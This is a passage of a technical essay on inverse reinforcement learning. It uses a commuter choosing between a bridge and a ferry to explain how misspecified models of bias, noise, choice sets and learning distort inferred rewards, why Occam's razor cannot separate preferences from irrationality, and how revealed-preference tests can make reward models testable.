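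Watching an agent can leave an observer further from the truth than not watching. Suppose that X pays either 2 or 0.5, the observer considers these equally likely, and X actually pays 2. The short-sighted agent takes the bridge on 40 of 100 mornings. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 expects a bridge share of 69.0% if X pays 2 and 36.6% if it pays 0.5. The observed 40% is much closer to the second figure, so this observer ends up with odds of about 42 million to 1 against the truth. An observer who assumes γ = 0.3 expects shares of 40.1% and 29.9%, and ends up with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the truth.

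The observer may not need to know the exact strength of the bias. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann noise. Even confusing the two simplest forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and a short horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. At the junction, an observer who guessed γ = 0.5 would estimate X's payoff at 1.2, which is well short of 2 but still puts X ahead of Y.

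### How close the model has to be

No behavioural model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Hong and colleagues prove one theorem that suggests it may not and another that shows it will under certain conditions. Both theorems use a list of parameters θ to describe the reward and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the model's error. This divergence is the log-probability of a choice under the real policy minus its log-probability under the assumed one, averaged over the agent's real choices. It is zero when the two policies are the same.

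The pessimistic theorem concerns agents with a continuous range of actions, such as a choice of departure time. For any log of departure times and any model the observer might use, there is an agent whose policy is as close to the model as you like and for which every logged time is a most likely choice, yet the squared error in the observer's estimate of θ is more than half the largest possible.

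We can build such an agent by starting with the observer's own model and choosing a true reward far from the one the observer would infer. Under that reward only, we add a narrow spike of extra probability around each logged time. Somebody who knew about the spikes could identify the true reward, since no other reward puts spikes there. The observer doesn't know about them, so it infers a reward far from the true one. Because the spikes can be as narrow as we like, the agent's actual policy barely differs from the one the observer assumes.

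The construction gives little reason to worry about real people, because it places the agent's peculiarities exactly where the data fall, after the fact. Only a tiny share of the agent's choices would fall on such narrow spikes, so the agent would almost never produce a log that lies entirely on them. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their optimistic theorem adds the condition that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for every state and action, the graph of the action's log-probability against θ curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Then

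average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right is over the states that the agent actually visits. The bound on the squared distance from the true reward is proportional to the divergence, so the observer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance.

With a long log, the argument is short. The observer picks the θ that fits best. The true θ fits worse than that under the observer's model, but by no more than the KL divergence, because a perfect model would beat it by only that much. And when the likelihood curves sharply, any θ far from the peak must fit much worse than the peak. So the true θ can't be far away. (This version of the argument needs log-concavity only in the observer's model, although Hong and colleagues require it of the agent as well.)

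We can check the theorem on the short-sighted commuter. Suppose X's payoff is between 0 and 3, and the observer again assumes γ = 0.9. Then c is 0.106 and the KL divergence is 0.177, so the error in the payoff is at most √(2 × 0.177/0.106) = 1.83. The actual error is 1.33, which is within the bound, but the observer's model is too inaccurate for the bound to be useful. If the commuter's γ were 0.85, the error would be only 0.11.

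### How plausible the condition is

Strong log-concavity is more restrictive than it looks. It requires a limit on the size of the rewards. A softmax flattens out when one option is much better than the other, so if X's payoff could be anything up to 10, c would drop to 0.0003 and the guaranteed limit on the error would rise to 36. With no limit on the payoff, no positive c works. The condition also fails if the reward can change without changing behaviour, because the likelihood is flat in that direction. Potential shaping is such a change, so the condition can hold only after the observer has removed that ambiguity by some other means. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a single reward fits best, but Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems.

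A third difficulty is that planning can violate log-concavity, which implies that an action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues find this implication natural, and for a single choice it often is. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But suppose the bridge leads to a town with two cafés, one worth θ and the other 10 − θ, and the ferry leads to a payoff of 6. The bridge is better if θ is below 4 or above 6, and worse if θ is between them. If the log records only the crossings, θ = 2 and θ = 8 fit it equally well, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

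Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid. Neither case is contrived in the way the spikes are. An action that leads to a further choice can become attractive for more than one reason, and most actions in a sequential problem lead to further choices.

The experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, a simulated agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or go on past pools of lava to a goal worth 3. Some agents underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, agents misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the KL divergence did.

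Hong and colleagues also trained a program to imitate the pooled flights of 10 people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As they gradually changed the observer's model from near-perfect play to this imitation, the inferred reward improved. Each of these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Flat directions and extra peaks are less likely with a single parameter, so the results may be better than they would be for a realistic reward.

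### Errors that a noise model tolerates

How much error is acceptable depends on what the observer will use the reward for. Under the looser of two standards that Skalse and Abate consider, the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model meets this standard if and only if the agent gives every action some probability and takes the best action most often in every state. It would do so for an agent that took the better crossing on 90% of mornings whatever the payoffs. The observer would always estimate the gap at log 9 ≈ 2.2 (with β = 1), which is usually wrong, but would rank the towns correctly. The model fails the standard for the short-sighted commuter because that commuter takes the better crossing on only 40.1% of mornings.

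The stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, which matters when a planner can't find the best one. Under this standard, the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models are robust to a wrong β but to no other error. The perfect-optimality model isn't robust to any error under either standard. In a summary for general readers in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call the optimality model highly sensitive and the Boltzmann model at least moderately robust, and place the soft-optimal model somewhere between them.

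None of the three models is robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor. Hong and colleagues derive a bound on the KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to the error in γ, which seems to contradict this result, but the two analyses allow different rewards.

Suppose the agent's γ is 0.90, the observer assumes 0.91, and both towns are one step beyond their crossings. If we take a reward that fits the log, subtract 910 from the bridge and add 1,000 to X, the observer regards the new reward as equally good, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 and the two changes cancel. But at the agent's real discount factor, X's extra reward is worth only 900, so the bridge route is worth 10 less than before, which reverses the ranking of the routes. With larger offsetting amounts, an even smaller error in γ would also reverse the ranking.

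Transition probabilities have the same weakness, for the same reason that a reward inferred in one environment may not transfer to another with slightly different transitions.

Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, so these hidden amounts are always possible. Hong and colleagues exclude them by limiting the size of rewards and assuming that only one reward function fits best. An observer who knew that X's payoff was at most 10 would be wrong about the bridge by roughly 0.1. The practical danger therefore depends on whether something outside the log, such as a prior or a restriction to a few features, keeps the hidden part of the reward small. Skalse and Abate still find the result about γ surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily.

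Skalse and Abate also ask whether small errors in the observed policy always lead to small errors in the reward. They prove that this holds only if very different rewards produce clearly different behaviour, which is never the case in a behavioural model where the policy varies continuously with the reward. For example, payoffs of 0.001 and 0 are the opposite of payoffs of 0 and 0.001, but switching from one to the other only changes the bridge's share from 50.025% to 49.975%. They acknowledge that the proof only shows a problem near a reward of zero, where the agent hardly cares what happens. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size would be a natural way to avoid it.

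### Options that the agent did not have

An observer can know exactly how an agent chooses and still be wrong about which options it had. Suppose the bridge is closed on two mornings in five and the observer doesn't know. An unbiased agent that takes the bridge on 73.1% of the mornings when it is open will take it on 43.9% of all mornings. The observer will then infer that Y's reward is 0.25 higher than X's.

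*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the best option was actually available to the person and by whether the robot's list of options was too short, too long or simply different. They tested the five combinations that a robot couldn't immediately detect, running 24 trials of each in simulated 20 × 20 gridworlds containing lava. The robot inferred a reward from a demonstration and planned with it. Regret was the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list of options instead of the right one.

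When the best option was on both lists, the errors did little harm on average. Regret averaged 0.04 when the robot's list was too short and −0.04, a slight gain, when it was too long. The two figures are equal and opposite because, if the person would pick the same option from either list, swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that, when both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is exactly zero. An error can help because a robot with the right list may still be unlucky in what the demonstration reveals.

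The results were worst when the best option was on the robot's list but unavailable to the person, and the person had other options that the list left out. Regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, although it was zero in the median trial. In the bad trials, the person chose the best of several poor routes, but that route was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

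Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list of options that is too long rather than too short, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst on the list. In the peanut example, though, the robot's list was too long, and the shopper bought the worst option on it because they had noticed only one packet. A longer list is safer when the person has considered several options, but riskier when habit or inattention has led them to consider only one.

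### Agents that are still learning

A newcomer to the junction makes a different pattern of mistakes, with most of them coming early. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such an agent, which sees the reward after each action and improves with practice, when the observer sees only the actions. They find that this depends on the behaviour the agent eventually settles into.

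A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per step falls to zero, where regret is the total reward it has missed by not taking the best action from the start. An observer can easily track the best action by predicting at each step that it is whatever the agent did last. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's total regret after T steps is at most f(T), then an observer who acts on these predictions misses at most 1 + f(T) in total reward.

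An observer can't always infer the sizes of a no-regret learner's payoffs. The learner may end up always taking the bridge, and the observer can then learn no more about the payoff gap from its log than from a perfect maximiser's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any prediction method, there is some no-regret learner whose payoffs the method will keep getting wrong by a fixed average amount, however long it observes the learner.

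A noise model gives a wrong answer for this agent, and the answer depends on the length of the log. Suppose that the true payoff gap is 1, and that the agent tries the ferry 20 times in its first weeks and then always takes the bridge. With β = 1, an observer who fits a softmax to the first 1,000 mornings estimates the gap at log(980/20) = 3.9. After 10,000 mornings the estimate is log(9,980/20) = 6.2, and it keeps rising with every further morning.

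The second kind of agent is a Boltzmann learner, which chooses by a softmax over its current estimates of the payoffs. The estimates approach the true payoffs, but β stays fixed, so the agent still makes mistakes after it has nothing left to learn. It keeps taking the ferry at a rate that depends on the payoff gap. The early, ill-informed choices make up less and less of the log, so the observer can recover the payoffs up to a constant by taking the logarithm of each action's frequency in the whole log.

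For example, suppose the true gap is 1 and the agent's estimate of it on morning t is 1 − 1/√t. Ignoring sampling error, the observer's estimate is about 0.81 after 100 mornings and 0.98 after 10,000. In problems with several states, the same method recovers the Q-values in each well-visited state up to a constant, so the usual ambiguity about the underlying rewards remains.

The two results differ because of the mistakes that remain at the end, not the speed of learning. The Boltzmann learner's guarantee requires a known β and weakens as the learner's least likely action becomes rarer. It is less clear which model suits a real learner. People usually get better at a task as they practise, which a fixed β doesn't allow for. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfect Boltzmann learner must eventually estimate every payoff exactly, which makes it a poor model of limited ability.

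### Building the bias into the model

If noise models misread biased agents, the obvious remedy is to include the biases in the model. Evans and colleagues modelled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and a step of one day, the agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). Thirty days later, it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). An agent with a constant discount factor γ never reverses its preference like this.

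The consequences depend on whether the agent foresees the change in its preferences. Evans and colleagues imagine two people who would rather eat at a vegetarian café than a doughnut shop. The naive one takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation there. The sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. To an observer who treats mistakes as random noise, the first person seems to like doughnuts and the second seems to be walking at random.

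Evans and colleagues' program evaluates all the explanations together. It starts with a prior over the payoffs, the agent's beliefs, the strength of discounting, the amount of noise and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, then computes the posterior over a grid of possible values. In one test, the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and made the detour to the café once, yet the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

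Evans and colleagues then showed the same three episodes to 50 people, of whom 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. In a sample this small, that is indistinguishable from an even split. The result still counts against the simple rule that people like best what they choose most, because about half of the judges rejected it. The agent was fictional, so it had no true preference to check their answers against. In a separate test where the judges knew nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge, both they and the program more often explained its route by a false belief or an ordinary preference than by temptation. A richer model therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it does include the alternative explanations.

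### Learning the bias from data

The program of Evans and colleagues can find only the biases its designers built into it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Once the network has been trained to plan as the demonstrator does, the observer can infer the reward by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward until the network's policy matches the observed one.

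The network that models how the demonstrator plans was trained in two ways. In the first, the observer learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the second, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then the observer adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. Both methods assume that the demonstrator has the same bias in every task.

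The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents, six that chose without noise and noisy versions of those six, on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The score is the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods in the table used the network, and the last used an exact calculation that assumes a nearly optimal agent.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
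|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Short-sighted, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Naive hyperbolic, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Among the methods that used the network, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But Shah and colleagues were disappointed by how much reward they lost by using a network at all. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners earned 87% to 89%. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones on every other demonstrator that chose without noise, even though its model of most of them was wrong. Shah and colleagues conclude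 that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

The noisy demonstrators complicate that conclusion. The exact planner did badly with them, earning as little as 8.7%, and its average over all 12 was well below that of either learned planner. The results favour an exact planner with a roughly correct model, including the noise, and Chan and colleagues' tests with exact inference support this reading.

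The scoring also makes short-sightedness look less harmful than it did in those tests. To score well on these grids, a planner mostly needs the location of the best square, so its reward can be wrong almost everywhere else. An observer who wanted to know how much the demonstrator valued each square would need a stricter measure.

The second method worked only because the network started out as a good planner. Without that start, the same joint training earned 2.6% of the maximum reward. It still predicted the demonstrators' moves on new maps better than any other method, with 72.4% accuracy for the optimal agent, compared with 63.6% with that start. Demonstrations alone don't show whether an agent is maximising one reward or minimising its opposite.

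## Whether any behaviour could rule out a reward

When an agent's ferry trips don't fit a proposed reward, an observer can explain a single trip as noise and a thousand trips as the result of a bias. An observer who allows for both may never have to give up the idea that the agent is pursuing some reward. But if no behaviour could count against that idea, the observer learns nothing about the agent from it.

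The softmax model can fit almost any policy. If the policy gives every action some chance, setting the reward for each action to the log of its probability reproduces the policy exactly. A softmax can't exactly fit a policy that never takes some action, but a large enough penalty on that action makes the fit as close as the observer likes, and the observer can't distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one using finite data. So if the reward is unrestricted, action frequencies from one environment can't refute the model.

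The order of the trips might rule out a reward. Under a softmax, yesterday's crossing has no influence on today's unless it is part of the state. Suppose the agent alternates between the bridge and the ferry every morning. Equal rewards for the two crossings fit how often the agent uses each, but they predict about 50 changes of crossing in 100 mornings, and the log contains 99. The observer can still fit the log by adding yesterday's crossing to the state and letting the reward favour the other one. So the order counts against the model only if the observer fixed the list of states beforehand.

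Knowing the reward doesn't help if the noise is unrestricted. Economists often analyse laboratory games with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses noisily and allows for the noise in the other players' choices. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that this model can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any game that a table of strategies and payoffs can describe. This holds even under strong restrictions on the hidden payoff shocks that make the choices noisy.

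Such a fit can arise at the junction. Suppose that the payoffs are known to be 2 for the bridge and 1 for the ferry, but the agent takes the ferry on 73% of mornings. A perfect maximiser would do this if the ferry's shock exceeded the bridge's by 1.1 on those mornings and fell short of it by 2.97 on the rest. The difference averages zero, so the shocks favour neither crossing overall. The explanation fails if the two shocks are independent draws from the same distribution, because the better crossing must then get at least half the trips. Haile and colleagues therefore discuss ways to test the model under additional assumptions.

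### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward and a behavioural model, which they call a planner. They place no restrictions on the planner, so it can be any function from rewards to policies. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy if the planner turns that reward into that policy. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so that a shortage of data is not an issue.

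Their first theorem is that, for every policy and every reward, some planner turns the reward into the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. At the junction, this planner takes the bridge on 73.1% of mornings whatever the payoffs are, so it is compatible with payoffs of 2 and 1, payoffs of 1 and 2, and equally negative payoffs for both towns.

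A second environment can remove some of the ambiguity due to potential shaping, but not this ambiguity. If the bridge's share falls to 26.9% after the engineers swap the destinations, the agent may want to reach X and usually succeed. It could just as well want to reach Y and usually pick the wrong crossing, both before and after the swap.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that limits how reliably an observer can choose the right action from records alone. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions. A procedure that sees only the records behaves the same way in both worlds, so its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, and longer records of the same kind don't change this.

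The potential loss is large too. Suppose payoffs can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and a helper has to choose a crossing for the agent. Always choosing the bridge could lose 2, if the bridge is worth −1 and the ferry 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest possible loss.

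Even if we know an agent's complete program, we may not be able to tell what its reward is. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. If the agent wants the first button pressed, the switch works like coercive brain surgery. If it wants the second one pressed, the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button the agent enjoys, in which case the agent is fully rational throughout.

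### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, would lead to the right planner and reward. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They listed three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs, which fit the behaviour without explaining it.

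| Planner | Reward | The agent according to this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Hates exactly what it does and does it anyway |

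(The second and third rows need an agent that always does the same thing in the same state. For a noisy agent, a softmax planner with the log-probability reward plays the part of the second row.)

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. Running the simplest compatible pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any row of the table. If the shortest program for the simplest pair has 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 50, each degenerate pair needs at most 10,050 bits. The extra instructions would still take 50 bits for a far more complicated agent.

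Behaviour also can't rule out the negative of the true reward. The negated reward produces the same behaviour when combined with a version of the agent's planner that flips the sign of any reward before using it, because the two sign changes cancel. This pair keeps every detail of how the agent plans and errs, so it isn't degenerate. It differs from the true pair only in treating everything the agent wants as something it wants to avoid.

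The reversed pair may be a few bits longer than the true one. This could matter because each extra bit halves a pair's weight under the usual simplicity prior, so a difference of 10 bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter pair. But the true pair isn't guaranteed to be the shorter one. A program that finds the largest of several numbers is normally no shorter than one that finds the smallest.

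Another possibility is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. This penalty seems to count against the table's second row, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find which one earns the 1. It doesn't count against the first row, where the planner runs the policy once and never uses the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the second and third rows become fast if the planner may read the reward's source code, since it can then find the policy inside and run it directly.

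Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each row of the table has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three rows, but an observer could still construct other degenerate pairs, such as one that uses the first row in half of the states and the second row in the rest.

### How far the argument reaches

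The length of a program depends on the programming language. The result would be false in a language that represents the true planner-reward pair with the single character 0 and needs millions of characters for every other pair. Switching between any two given languages changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, those in which simple steps such as flipping a sign or applying a planner to a reward take little code. Defining what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open problem.

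To design a language that favours the true pair, the designer must already know the true pair, or at least what true pairs tend to look like. The inference would then depend on that knowledge, and simplicity would add nothing.

The other weak point is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to account for that difference. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, that some change their minds when they hear an argument, and that people have studied the question for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating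 what people want from how they fail to get it.

These points show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy, which is complex too. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked by applying that person's planner to that person's reward, the true pair could be slightly shorter than the degenerate pairs built from that program. The disagreements are better evidence for the conjecture because they suggest that choosing a pair takes information that isn't in the behaviour, though they don't show how much.

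The argument doesn't undermine the preference for simple laws that has served physics well. A physicist could also put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and leave the laws of nature empty, but physicists use the preference mainly to predict experiments they haven't run, and the results can show that they were wrong. Here the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all the compatible pairs agree about it, so no further behaviour could show that the observer chose the wrong pair. Even if the true pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be about as simple, so the problem of the sign doesn't depend on the conjecture.

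### Assumptions that separate the rewards

People judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. They see this as a reason to find the smallest set of assumptions that would let us infer what someone wants, and those who replied mostly disagree about how hard that is.

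One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to rule out the wrong rewards. In the commenter's example, someone picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves. The reversed reward implies that they wanted to stab themselves, so common sense can discard it. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward is easy to exclude, but replied that a great many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one, and that an observer who excluded them case by case would end up specifying the right reward by hand. The commenter, however, was arguing that one such case excludes a large family of rewards. Neither of them showed how large the remaining family is.

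A more systematic assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the reversed reward, since a planner that minimises the agent's reward does worse than chance. But the assumption can be false where it matters most. Another commenter imagined that, for reasons nobody yet understands, people's actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An observer who made this assumption would infer that people want that future.

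*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. An observer who accepts it gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Suppose the agent takes the bridge on 62% of mornings when it is rushed and on 88% when it has time to think. If it wants to reach X, thinking improves its choices. If it wants to reach Y, it spends effort thinking and does worse as a result, which resource rationality rules out. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and expected them to be extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

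*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and adds data from tasks where the reward is known. If someone is known to earn 2 in X and 1 in Y, and takes the bridge on most mornings, the reversed planner is wrong for that task. Shah and colleagues used such data to learn a model of the demonstrator's biases, whereas *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes learning the step from behaviour to reward directly. As with calibrating β, the data help only if the person plans the same way in tasks where the reward is not known.

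Another option is to ask the agent. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable statements of preference among the evidence that can distinguish two worlds. But the agent's statements may not be reliable, because speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that makes an agent board the wrong ferry could also make it give the wrong answer.

The agent's internal workings may provide better evidence than its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as though he has that hand, but Alice calls his bet rather than folding. She may want money and judge from the odds of the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent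 with both rewards, though they are exact opposites for this hand.

Suppose someone could read the procedure in Alice's head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants money. If it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob to win. This works only if that person knows which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain are much harder to label than the variables in a program.

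### Restrictions that make a reward testable

Behaviour can contradict an observer's assumptions once they are restrictive enough. Suppose that only the towns carry reward, that the agent follows a softmax with a fixed β, and that it knows where each crossing goes. The log-odds of the bridge are β(x − y) before the swap and −β(x − y) afterwards, so they must sum to zero. If the agent chooses the bridge with probability 73.1% before the swap, it must choose it with probability 26.9% afterwards.

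With 1,000 mornings in each arrangement, the standard error of the sum is about 0.10. If the share stays at 73.1%, the sum is 2, which is 20 standard errors from zero and refutes the model. If the share falls to 35%, the sum is 0.38, almost four standard errors from zero. With only 100 mornings in each, the same 0.38 would be 1.2 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

Weaker restrictions rule out less behaviour. If β can change when the destinations do, the share only has to move to the other side of 50%, so a share of 35% is allowed but 73.1% is ruled out. The same prediction holds for any noise law under which the agent takes the better crossing more than half the time.

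Unchanged odds show that at least one of the restrictions is false, but they don't show which. The agent may like the view from the bridge, or it may not have noticed the swap. If it hasn't noticed, it should change its behaviour once someone shows it where the ferry goes. If it likes the view, it should still prefer the bridge when both crossings lead to X.

Even a reward that assigns payoffs to both towns and crossings can be tested, given enough environments. Some such reward fits any two shares before and after the swap, as the earlier equations showed. But if the engineers then send both crossings to X, the log-odds of taking the bridge must be the average of the first two. Suppose the bridge's share was 73.1% before the swap and 40.1% after it, giving log-odds of 1 and −0.4. Their average, 0.3, corresponds to a share of 57.4%. If the agent instead takes the bridge on 80% of a long run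 of mornings when both crossings lead to X, no fixed payoffs for the crossings and towns can explain all three logs with a fixed β.

The observer could respond by letting the reward depend on the combination of crossing and town, so that reaching X by ferry has a value of its own. A reward of this kind can fit any three logs. A fourth log, with both crossings leading to Y, provides a new test, because the log-odds from the third and fourth arrangements must add up to the same total as those from the first two.

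### Revealed-preference tests

Economists call the reward from a set of purchases its utility, and they test whether any utility function could account for what someone buys as prices change. The test doesn't require a softmax or any formula for the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents such tests as a form of IRL.

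Suppose a commuter has 30 to spend on trips each month. In January a bridge trip costs 2 and a ferry trip 1, and the commuter buys 12 bridge trips and 6 ferry trips. In February the prices are swapped, and the commuter buys 6 bridge trips and 12 ferry trips. February's trips would have cost only 24 in January, so the commuter could have bought them with 6 left over, and must prefer January's. But January's trips would also have cost 24 in February, so the commuter must prefer February's. No utility function that rises with every extra trip is consistent with both months' choices.

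The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which forbids circles of this kind of any length. Afriat proved in 1967 that obeying it is also enough. If a finite set of purchases contains no such circle, some utility function explains all of them. Write pₖ for the prices in month k and xₖ for the purchases. An equivalent test is whether there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of months k and s,

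φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ × (cost of xₛ at prices pₖ − cost of xₖ at prices pₖ)

Here φₖ is the utility of month k's purchases, and λₖ is the extra utility from one more unit of money that month. For the commuter, the inequalities are φ(Feb) ≤ φ(Jan) − 6λ(Jan) and φ(Jan) ≤ φ(Feb) − 6λ(Feb). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −6 × [λ(Jan) + λ(Feb)], which is impossible when both λs are positive.

If the commuter had instead bought more of whichever trip was cheaper, say 6 bridge and 18 ferry trips in January and the reverse in February, the purchases would pass. Each month's choice would have cost 42 in the other month, so the commuter could not have afforded it then. The test also gives a prediction for March. If every trip then costs 1.5 and the commuter has 36 to spend, enough for 24 trips, both earlier choices are affordable, and GARP requires the commuter to buy between 6 and 18 bridge trips.

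The prediction is a range because many utility functions fit the same purchases. Any increasing transformation of a utility function fits equally well, so the test shows the order of preferences but not their strength. The test is possible only because it requires that more is better. Without that requirement, a constant utility would explain everything, as it did for a perfect maximiser at the junction. Prices also have to vary in the right way. Purchases from a single month always pass, as do purchases from any number of months if no month's choice was affordable in another.

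### Allowing for noise in the tests

Afriat's test is as strict as perfect optimality, since one careless purchase can make the data fail it. Krishnamurthy describes two ways to relax it. One is to measure how badly the data fail by finding the largest share of months consistent with GARP, which is one half for the original commuter. The other is to count one choice as preferred to another only if the other would have left more than a set share of the budget unspent. The contradiction disappears if that share is set at 20% in both months. This makes the commuter 80% efficient, but it doesn't show whether 80% is good enough.

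The other way is a statistical test, which assumes that the true purchases obey GARP but that the observer sees them with random errors whose distribution is known. The observer first finds the smallest allowance T that makes the inequalities solvable when λₖT is added to the right-hand side of each one. For the commuter, T is 6. The observer then simulates the errors many times to estimate how often they are large enough to require an allowance of that size, and rejects utility maximisation if that frequency is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%. Krishnamurthy proves that the test rejects a true maximiser no more often than the threshold.

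Whether the commuter's purchases rule out utility maximisation depends on the assumed size of the errors. Suppose each count of trips has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Errors large enough to explain the purchases would then occur 5.8% of the time, so the observer can't quite reject utility maximisation. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they would occur less than once in 5,000 times, and the observer can reject it.

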